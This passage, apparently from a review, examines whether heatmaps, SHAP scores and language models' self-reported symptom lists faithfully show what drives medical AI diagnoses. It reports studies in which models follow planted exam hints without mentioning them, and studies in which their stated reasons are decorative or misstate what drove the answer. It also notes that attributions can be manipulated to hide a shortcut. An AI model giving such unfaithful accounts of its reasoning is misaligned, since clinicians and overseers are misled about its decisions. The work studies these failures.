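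Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. For a classifier that relied on a shortcut, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible shortcuts. A rating of 3 barely counts as rejecting the classifier, and the only group that did reject it had been given a warning and a different kind of explanation, which tests concepts that the user names in advance. The participants were not clinicians, so separate experiments are needed to find out whether clinicians notice shortcuts.

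Searching many heatmaps at once is more promising than inspecting them one by one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a technique that groups the heatmaps of many cases to find the distinct strategies a model uses. It also reports that audits based on explanations have repeatedly exposed hidden faults in accurate models. Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, automate such an audit, partly because a network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray using signs people can't see.

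Some support for this comes from tables of data. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) simulated records that reached the same class by different routes. The raw data showed no meaningful groups, but the SHAP values formed the same four main groups for a decision tree, a boosted forest and a neural network. A developer who grouped thousands of patients' heatmaps in the same way might find that one cluster of pneumonia diagnoses depends mostly on the clinic code. A developer or an auditor would have to do this, because a clinician sees one patient's heatmap at a time. The method also works only if the heatmaps reflect what the model uses, and a developer can manipulate attributions to hide a model's reliance on a feature.

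### Scrambled models

Planting a shortcut requires training a new model. An easier test is to replace an existing model's learned weights with random numbers and generate the heatmap again. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't have been showing what the model learned.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the source of the experiment with randomised image models described earlier, introduced this test. Its simplest example is a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradients are w₁ and w₂, so changing the weights has to change the explanation. For deep networks, the test randomises either all the layers, in stages, or a single layer at a time. A companion test retrains the model on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model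 or its training data.

Most of the methods that a symptom heatmap would use have done better. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responded to scrambling. For integrated gradients on one image network, the rank correlation between the maps before and after scrambling fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomized.

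*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) counters that the result depends on the images. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a map has little else to highlight, whatever the weights are. The paper therefore uses images with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one model to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test, which somewhat weakens the case against it, but its false alarms in the tag experiment are still a reason for caution.

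Results from 2026 suggest that a pass applies only to the combination of method, model and data tested, so a published pass for a method is weak evidence about a developer's own system. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested Grad-CAM, which colours an image according to the features in one of the network's last layers. They scrambled the final layer of DenseNet-121, a widely used image network, and the correlation between the maps before and after was 0.03, a clear pass. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used integrated gradients on a network of the same design and got 0.51, which they call a marginal failure. Their two other networks passed, with 0.26 and −0.16.

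### Agreement with radiologists

Radiologists can mark where a disease appears on an X-ray, and many studies treat these marks as the right answer for a heatmap. The best-known comparison is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022), which tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on images from CheXpert, a public Stanford collection. The tests covered three types of network and ten findings, according to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set so that the heatmaps could be compared with human performance. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists with every type of network, The Decoder reported.

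Chapagai and colleagues used the same outlines to test their own models. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a newer type of network. The radiologists' points fell inside it for 88.8%. Results also varied widely by disease. In other images, DenseNet-121's maps located an enlarged heart 96% of the time but thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time. *XBench* (2025), which tested seven models that link images to text, likewise found that they performed poorly on small lesions.

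Some of the agreement also comes from anatomy. The heart is always in roughly the same place, so a map can highlight an enlarged heart without any information from the model. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this by drawing a box around the hottest region of each map, then moving the box, at the same size, to another position such as the centre of the image. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position overlapped at least loosely with the radiologist's box every time. Of the remaining seven findings, Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, reliably beat the moved boxes on only two to four. The test can be passed, since radiologists did so on four to seven of the seven or eight findings in a similar comparison.

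Qiu also tested whether maps that agree with radiologists are more faithful. He covered one small square of the X-ray at a time, recorded how much the network's score changed, and correlated those changes with the map's values. The third map in the comparison, PACE, is his own. It multiplies the class activation map by a map of how unusual each part of the image looks compared with 1,000 other X-rays.

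| Map (DenseNet-121) | Boxes that loosely overlap the radiologist's | Correlation with the effect of covering each square |
|---|---|---|
| Class activation | 53% | 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 57% | 0.20 |
| PACE | 64% | 0.15 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Half of PACE comes from a network that plays no part in the diagnosis, so PACE is better at finding abnormal tissue and worse at explaining the model. The map of unusual regions on its own, with no input from the diagnostic network, agreed with radiologists about as often as the class activation map did. The evidence for PACE's lead in overlap is weak, because the lead disappears under two other rules for drawing the box and Qiu made his design choices on the same boxes he used for scoring. The evidence for its lower faithfulness is stronger, since that result appeared in all three networks he trained and again in a second collection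 of X-rays.

Agreement can also be low when the heatmap is faithful. A radiologist outlines the disease, so a faithful map of the model that relied on the chest drain would score close to zero for overlap. Agreement with expert marks therefore measures whether the heatmap highlights the disease and looks plausible. It is evidence of faithfulness only when the tester already knows that the model uses the disease itself, which is usually what the tester is trying to find out.

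Chapagai and colleagues tested whether odd-looking maps can reveal wrong diagnoses. They used more than 300,000 decisions per model, on images from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford and from two hospitals in Hanoi, and scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. In the Hanoi images, 56.6% of the findings flagged by DenseNet-121 were wrong. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered this to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the model was most confident lowered it to 42.1%. At the training hospital, selecting by map was slightly worse than keeping every finding. Adding the map score to a confidence score calibrated at the training hospital helped negligibly at best, and in Hanoi it made DenseNet-121's error detection worse.

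Concentration on the chest is a crude measure. A radiologist looking at the map might notice more, but the study included no radiologists. Still, Zain and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using boxes around the actual abnormalities, in an audit of 1,528 maps from VinDr-CXR, the same Vietnamese collection. In false positives, where the model named the wrong disease, the map concentrated on real abnormal areas 9.8% more than expected if its highlighting were unrelated to them. For one of the three networks, the map highlighted the abnormality in about half of the cases where the model missed the disease. The audit used a single dataset and left out three important findings, including collapsed lung.

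### From pixels to symptoms

The finding that wrong diagnoses come with plausible maps very probably also applies to cases like a program mistaking a lung clot for angina. The logic of planting and scrambling applies too, but the measurements need some changes.

Unknown shortcuts should be easier to find in a table, because every input has a name. A shortcut can even appear in the heatmap of a patient who doesn't have it. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to the probability of a disease if the record contains a certain hospital code, and half of patients have that code. For a patient without it, a population baseline gives the code a score of −0.4 and a visible blue bar. If the baseline is a single patient who also lacks the code, the score is zero and the heatmap doesn't show the shortcut. Shortcuts are harder to find when they are part of an ordinary symptom. If the staff at one hospital record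 leg swelling only when they already suspect heart failure, the model partly learns their suspicion. The heatmap then shows leg swelling in red, which looks sensible. This is the closest equivalent in symptom data to the blurred background, and clinicians can't detect it by looking at the heatmap.

Scrambling a model's weights needs care as a test because symptom lists are short. With a symptom-free baseline, only the symptoms the patient has can be coloured, so the heatmaps before and after scrambling will look alike. The tester has to compare the order and signs of the scores. With five symptoms, a random order has a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the original about 12% of the time, so the test needs many patients and several scrambled models. A forest of decision trees has no weights to scramble, but the developer can shuffle the diagnoses in the training data and retrain it. A hospital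 with a closed tool can't scramble the weights or retrain the model.

Comparison with experts changes the most. An X-ray heatmap has to locate a small area among thousands of pixels, whereas a symptom heatmap only ranks a few findings that are already on the screen. If a doctor marks two of a patient's five findings as important, picking two at random will include at least one of them 70% of the time. The equivalent of Qiu's moved boxes would be a display that does not use the model and colours whichever symptoms doctors most often mark for that disease. If the real heatmap agrees with doctors no better than this display does, the agreement is no evidence that the heatmap contains any information from the model. The tester would also need enough patients with each disease, which is difficult for rare diseases. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) dropped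 one collection of chest X-rays because its classes were too unbalanced for a meaningful evaluation.

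## Language models that name the symptoms behind a diagnosis

A language model can fill a symptom heatmap without any attribution method. The developer asks the model for a diagnosis and the findings that mattered most, and the display colours the findings the model lists. This list is part of the model's output, not a measurement of how each finding affected the diagnosis. SHAP and integrated gradients do measure effects on the output, by changing the model's input or tracing gradients back to it, but their heatmaps look much the same on screen.

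*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) describes the importance scores a model writes when asked as a "not necessarily faithful approximation" of scores computed from its internals. On a general language task, the written scores became less faithful after the models were compressed to save memory, especially for small models. This is a concern for any hospital that runs a compressed model on its own computers.

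Importance scores can also come from a different model. *LLM4CKD* (2026), on screening for chronic kidney disease, trains a conventional model on the same data as a stand-in for the language model and computes SHAP values for the stand-in. The language model itself may rely on different features. The word "faithfulness" can also be misread, because *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean how closely a model follows the evidence in its prompt.

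### Why a fluent list can miss the cause

A language model generates its list of symptoms the same way it generates the rest of its text, one word at a time from statistical patterns in its training data. Textbooks and case reports often pair angina with pain on exertion. Once the model has answered "angina", it is likely to list "pain on exertion", whether or not those words in the patient's record led to the diagnosis. Nothing in this process checks the list against the computation that produced the diagnosis.

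*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) gives an example from matching database records, in which a model assigned importance scores to attributes. According to the model's own explanation, it ranked the attributes by domain knowledge. In medicine, that rule would produce a list of textbook symptoms. The explanation is itself a self-report, so it only suggests that the model used this rule.

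Planted hints give firmer evidence, because the tester knows what changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) took 100 US medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset and added a hint to each that named one option as correct. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time.

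The researchers searched for set phrases, so they may have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint. Whether omitting the hint makes the reasoning unfaithful is also disputed. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a paper whose title states that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Even so, a reader would mostly have seen clinical reasons for an answer that the hint had determined. A suspected diagnosis in a referral letter could well affect a model in the same way.

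### Removing the concepts a model cites

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested self-reported lists directly. They gave six models 150 MedQA questions, each with a short case and five possible answers. They asked each model for step-by-step reasoning, three to five key clinical concepts, one answer and a confidence score. They then removed each cited concept from the question in turn and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the removed concept as causal.

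By this criterion, only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causal, with 19.2% for symptoms and 31.8% for anatomical findings. The causal share was lower when the model's answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was incorrect (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. They infer that a model can reach the right answer through a shortcut and then give a plausible clinical explanation. They also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared under 9% of their cited concepts.

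Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further evaluation would most likely show. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited five concepts:

| Cited concept | Answer after removal | Verdict |
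|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Same | Unused |
| Cardiac anomalies | Double bubble sign (a blocked bowel) | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Same | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Different | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Different | Causal |

The explanation therefore scores three out of five, or 0.60. But neither DiGeorge syndrome nor hypoparathyroidism appears in the case as the paper quotes it. The model inferred the syndrome, and hypoparathyroidism is another name for the answer option it chose. The result would not show that the model relied on the concept, because the answer changed by chance if the researchers had nothing to remove, and it had to change if they deleted the answer option.

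The conclusion about the heart defect is also doubtful, because in another test Bolla and colleagues reworded this question three times without changing its clinical content, and one rewording changed GPT-4o-mini's answer. The unchanged answer in the first row also doesn't show that the model ignored the jaw and palate, since the heart defect alone may be enough to suggest DiGeorge syndrome.

### How much of the 23% is chance

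Exam cases usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so this test, like deletion tests, can miss redundant ones. It also counts a concept as unused if it raises the probability of the chosen answer without changing the answer, for example from 60% to 95%. For both reasons, 23.3% may be too low.

Chance pushes the figure the other way. Bolla and colleagues describe no control in which they asked the unaltered question again. They did run every question ten times for a separate measure, answer consistency, which is the share of runs that give the same answer. Subtracting it from 100% gives a rough idea of how often the answer changes by itself:

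| Model | Answer changes with no removal (estimate) | Answer changes when a cited concept is removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |

If the removal test used the same settings as the repeated runs, OpenBioLLM's score is about what chance would produce. Across the six models, the average score is 25% and the average from chance is 12%, so chance could account for roughly half of the apparent effects. It could account for more, because two runs differ from each other at least as often as one run differs from the most common answer.

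Chance and uncertainty also explain the correctness paradox without assuming that models use shortcuts. Models tend to be wrong on questions where they are uncertain, and an uncertain model changes its answer more easily, whatever the researcher removes. This fits the paper's other findings that the share of causal concepts was higher on hard questions and fell as answers became more consistent. On the questions where MedGemma's answers were least consistent, 90% of its cited concepts counted as causal. Because the test gives its highest scores when a model is nearly undecided, it partly measures uncertainty.

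The study also lacked a test of uncited concepts, which would have served the same purpose as the random control in a deletion test. If removing an uncited concept changes the answer almost as often as removing a cited one, readers can learn almost nothing about the model from the list.

Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. The headline figure is 23.3%, but the scores in its tables average 25%. DeepSeek's reasoning has a stability score of 0.66 in one table and 0.59 in another. MiniMax's consistency is given as both 0.91 and 0.93, and it is labeled the highest of the six models in one table, although MedGemma's is 0.96. These discrepancies are too small to change the overall findings, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact decimals.

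The symptom figure is less reliable than the headline figure. It appears to be based on 30 of 156 concepts, which gives an error range of about 14% to 26%, and that range includes the overall figure. The 900 lists must have contained at least 2,700 concepts, and exam cases are full of symptoms, so the rules that sorted concepts into categories probably missed many symptoms.

The answer usually stayed the same when one cited concept was removed, so a clinician should not assume that the diagnosis depends on a symptom marked red because the model cited it. For DeepSeek and MedGemma, removing a cited concept changed the answer far more often than it seems to change by chance, so their lists probably did include some influential concepts. The study doesn't show that the models made up the other reasons afterwards, that correct answers came from shortcuts, or that symptoms are less reliable than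 other findings.

### Checking what the explanation leaves out

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had already published a design that deals with both missing controls. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists all the concepts in a question, whether or not the explanation cites them, and rewrites the question without each one in turn. The model under test then answers every version 50 times. The effect of a concept is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the answers shift:

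effect = Σ P(answer after removal) × log( P(answer after removal) / P(answer before) )

The sum runs over the possible answers. If a model with two options chose the first in 90% of runs before the removal and 60% after it, the effect would be 0.31. The first option would still be the most common answer, so a single re-query would often miss the change.

Matton and colleagues also recorded how often the explanations cited each concept. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between concepts' effects and their citation rates, so it is high when the explanations cite the most influential concepts most often. On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide, from 0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude, so the ranking means little. The explanations were probably related, though loosely, to what influenced the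 answers.

One case describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks about long-term treatment. For Claude, the results include:

| Concept | Effect on the answer | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |

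The most influential concept, the woman's mental status, never appeared in an explanation. A test that removes only cited concepts cannot detect this omission, and a self-reported heatmap would leave mental status uncoloured. The example is open to doubt, however, because the sentence that describes the woman as alert also notes that she is anorexic, so a careless rewrite could have deleted the main clue to the diagnosis.

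Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the helper model sometimes makes mistakes and that their method cannot always handle correlated concepts, the same redundancy problem described earlier. When other researchers applied the method to breast cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent ones.

### Newer models and edited facts

In the study that used hints, Afolabi and colleagues also ran the removal test on more recent models. They required each reasoning step to quote the question word for word, so every cited passage was in the question and could be removed, unlike DiGeorge syndrome in the newborn case. Replacing one passage with a redaction mark changed the answer for about 10% of steps.

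That doesn't mean these models are less faithful than the six that Bolla and colleagues tested. Those six answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, probably with higher confidence, so any edit would change their answers less often. The paper also reports that removals improved predictions more often than they harmed them, but this compares the share of wrong answers corrected with the share of right answers spoiled, and there were far fewer wrong answers (only eight for ChatGPT-5). Accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals, so they spoiled more answers than they corrected.

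In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited facts instead of deleting them. They changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", swapped mild and severe, or altered the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of more than 10,000 such edits, tested on 11 open models, the written reasoning did not mention the new fact and the answer stayed the same. For example, Llama 3.1 kept reasoning about acute mountain sickness when asked about the chronic form.

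Two clinicians found that 98.5% of a sample of 197 edits left the original answer defensible, so the unchanged answers are less of a concern than the reasoning, which rarely mentioned the change. Some of these omissions are reasonable, because a good explanation need not mention a patient's new age if age is irrelevant. But further tests add to the concern. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning text and letting the model continue hardly changed accuracy in most models, and prompting for reasoning did not improve accuracy over asking for the answer directly.

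Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what drove the answer. A decorative list of symptoms could still name the right ones.

Training for longer reasoning helped only partly. The rate was 80% for HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, and 51% for a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. In another 36% of edits tested on the DeepSeek model, the answer changed but the reasoning never mentioned the edited fact. The researchers could not measure these rates for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 because they had stored only those models' answers.

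The study also confirms how much a control matters. Across all 14 models, edits meant to matter changed answers at most eight percentage points more often than harmless edits, such as paraphrases or an added irrelevant sentence. The models always gave their most likely output, so small changes in wording were enough to change answers without random sampling.

### Predicting the answer for a similar patient

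*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion with some of the newest models in this literature, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The study used seven datasets, including three medical ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer recurrence. A model classified a patient and explained why. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for another patient from the same dataset who differed in at most two features. If the explanation revealed how the first model decides, it should have made these predictions more accurate.

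Prediction accuracy rose for all 18 models. For GPT-5.2, it rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removes about a third of the errors. The comparison patients came from real data, so the design avoids the strange records that deletion creates.

However, a second experiment suggests that most of this benefit has little to do with a model's self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations removed 30% to 36% of prediction errors, depending on the model family, and the replacements removed 28% to 33%. A model with no access to the workings of the one it was explaining therefore provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The remainder is consistent across families and seems to come from real self-knowledge, but a clinician reading a list of symptoms would mostly be getting general medical reasoning.

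Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, including 7.7% of GPT-5.2's and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. In the breast cancer data, this was 1.8 times as likely when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy. Mayne and colleagues checked whether random variation in the models' answers caused the wrong predictions, but it was a smaller problem than poor explanations. For two open models, explanations removed about 35% of the errors, while a predictor that knew each model's most likely answers would have removed 78% for one and 91% for the other.

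### Comparing the designs

| Study | Models | Method | Allowance for chance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matton and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Remove every concept, cited or not | 50 answers per version | Correlation of 0.30 to 0.50 between effect and citation |
| Afolabi and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Redact quoted passages | None reported | Answer changes for about 10% of steps |
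| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini and five open models | Remove cited concepts | None reported | Answer changes for 23% to 25% of concepts |
| Xu and colleagues | 14, mostly small open models | Edit clinical facts | No random sampling; harmless edits for comparison | Neither reasoning nor answer registers 73% of edits |
| Mayne and colleagues | 18, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Predict the answer for a similar patient | Ceiling estimated for two models | Predictions improve by 4 to 11 percentage points |

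The percentages measure different things, so they shouldn't be used to rank the models. By October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had replaced the flagship models tested in all five studies, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were several generations old. Their successors may not give better explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among small models, but saw no clear trend among the commercial ones. A developer would have to test the version used in the product and retest it after each update.

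All five studies also used fixed answer options, while a diagnostic tool usually produces a ranked list of diseases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning and recommends extending removal tests to ranked lists. Testers could then record whether a disease moves down the ranking, which is a more sensitive measure than whether the answer changes. The review found no clinical study that compared a model's internal processing with its stated reasons.

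Training is a possible remedy. Because nobody has truly faithful explanations to use as examples, *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trains models on explanations built around the word that an attribution method ranks highest. Symptom lists from a model trained this way would reproduce the attribution method's errors.

A developer could also ask the model for the smallest change to the record that would alter its diagnosis, which is easier to check. The software can make that change, run the model again and show the statement only if the diagnosis does change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that, on general tasks, success at this rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that naming a realistic change that would justify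 a different answer is not the same as naming the facts behind the current one. The display would therefore have to state only the change and its effect, for example "without the pain on exertion, this tool would suggest pleurisy".

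## Experiments on clinicians' diagnoses

Tests on a model can't show whether its heatmap helps the doctor who reads it. Few experiments compare clinicians who get a recommendation and an explanation with clinicians who get only the same recommendation, and most of these used explanations of images rather than symptoms.

### What a trial has to compare

When doctors do better with an AI prediction and a heatmap than they do alone, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that separated the two effects. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction plus a heatmap. The heatmap added 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Without the prediction-only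 condition, it would have seemed to add six. Of the changes of mind that the explanations prompted, 31% were incorrect.

A trial also needs cases in which the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people more likely to follow it will raise their accuracy, even an explanation with no useful content. The same compliance lowers accuracy when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance on an automated system's suggestions is called automation bias, and a trial without wrong advice can't detect it.

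### Deliberately biased models

Jabbour and colleagues published a trial in *JAMA* in 2023 that met both requirements. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician reviewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Two cases came without AI, to measure baseline accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to receive explanations with these predictions and the other 231 to receive the predictions alone.

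Baseline accuracy was 73.0%, with a 95% interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. The model's predictions changed it as follows:

| Model and display | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

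With the biased models, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2. The explanations may therefore have had no effect, done slight harm, or prevented more than half of the loss. The extra 1.5 points with the standard model are also uncertain, since the two intervals largely overlap.

The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray, not of the symptoms. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs such as low bone density. To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the bones were highlighted, guess that the model was using them to estimate age, and discount the prediction. A symptom heatmap could mark "age 82" in dark red, so the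 trial may underestimate how well a symptom display would expose this shortcut. But pneumonia is more common in old age, so a clinician might think the highlighting was reasonable.

Half of the predictions came from biased models, far more than a hospital would knowingly accept. The trial therefore shows how much a bad prediction can harm a diagnosis, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen in practice.

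### Lay people and physicians looking at skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several types of explanation with a plain prediction. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who edited facts in exam questions.) *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the prediction with one of four additions: the model's confidence, a heatmap, similar images, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

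In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma. The AI tool gave correct advice on ten moles and incorrect advice on two. The last column of the table shows the results calculated for a tool that was right only half the time, assuming its correct and incorrect advice had the same effects as in the experiment.

| Display | Change when the tool was right | Change when the tool was wrong | Overall change (tool 83% accurate) | Overall change if the tool were 50% accurate |
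|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | −3.0 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | −2.9 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | −3.1 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | −3.9 |

The written explanations made people follow the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. They ranked first overall only because the tool was usually right, and with the less accurate tool they would rank last. An average over all cases therefore partly reflects how many wrong predictions the researchers included. Results with the heatmap hardly differed from those with the plain prediction in any column, so the heatmap did little to persuade people to follow the tool and didn't help them reject its wrong predictions.

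The other main experiment involved 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years of practice. They looked at photographs of skin conditions without any patient history and typed up to three diagnoses for each. The tool was right in about 79% of cases. The physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time without the tool, and this rose by 21.5 percentage points when they used it. The tool's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to its errors.

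The data support this conclusion only weakly. If the cases with wrong advice were about as hard as the others, the physicians would have misdiagnosed nearly nine in ten of them without the tool, so bad advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy. They also seem to have been cautious about good advice, since only about a third of their first diagnoses were correct even though the tool was right four times in five. A correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in their list of three about 60% of the time, up from 16%, so many apparently added the tool's suggestion below their own. This is a sensible way to use a tool, but it doesn't show that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

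Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty by giving the same cases to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the tool was right, and found that a larger share of students than physicians were deferential. However, this measure partly reflects skill. Each participant saw two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the tool and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three-in-four chance of missing all of them, and so would usually be counted as deferential. This could also explain why deferential physicians were less accurate before they saw the tool's advice.

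In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that physicians did best with a prediction and no explanation. The prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points and the written explanation raised it by 17.7, but the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with the written explanation to 4.4 points better. The trial therefore doesn't establish that explanations make physicians less accurate. The written explanation improved lay people's average accuracy the most, but it gave physicians no detectable advantage over the prediction alone.

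The written explanations may have helped physicians in another way. Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better with these explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can order another test, although the experiment didn't examine what the physicians would have done next.

Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's, and the others saw the tool's first. The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. But among physicians who received written explanations, seeing the tool's answer first raised the deferential share by 19 points. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in physicians' resilience. The finding is tentative because of the problems with the measure, but asking clinicians for their own diagnosis first seems an easy precaution.

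### Scores over blood tests, records and symptoms

The most direct comparison of SHAP with no explanation measured acceptance of the advice instead of accuracy. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) asked 63 surgeons and physicians to decide on blood products for patients before surgery. They made each decision before and after seeing a support system's advice, which was shown as a result alone, with SHAP, or with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each participant saw six cases in each format. Acceptance was highest when the clinical explanation was included.

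The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, define as

(final decision − initial decision) / (advice − initial decision)

A weight of 0 means the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the system recommends six and she changes her order to four, the weight is 0.5. It is the same whether the patient needs six units, and the change improved her order, or needs two, and the change made it worse. The higher acceptance therefore shows that clinical wording is persuasive, but not that it led to better orders. In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) also studied how much explanations influence the use of advice,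 with healthcare assistants, nurses and doctors who received forecasts of diagnoses.

Nagendran and colleagues gave doctors some deliberately unsafe advice and tracked where the doctors looked. In a hospital simulation suite, 19 intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a safe or unsafe recommendation that the researchers had made up, along with four explanations on the same screen. One explanation showed feature importance, the closest equivalent to a symptom heatmap.

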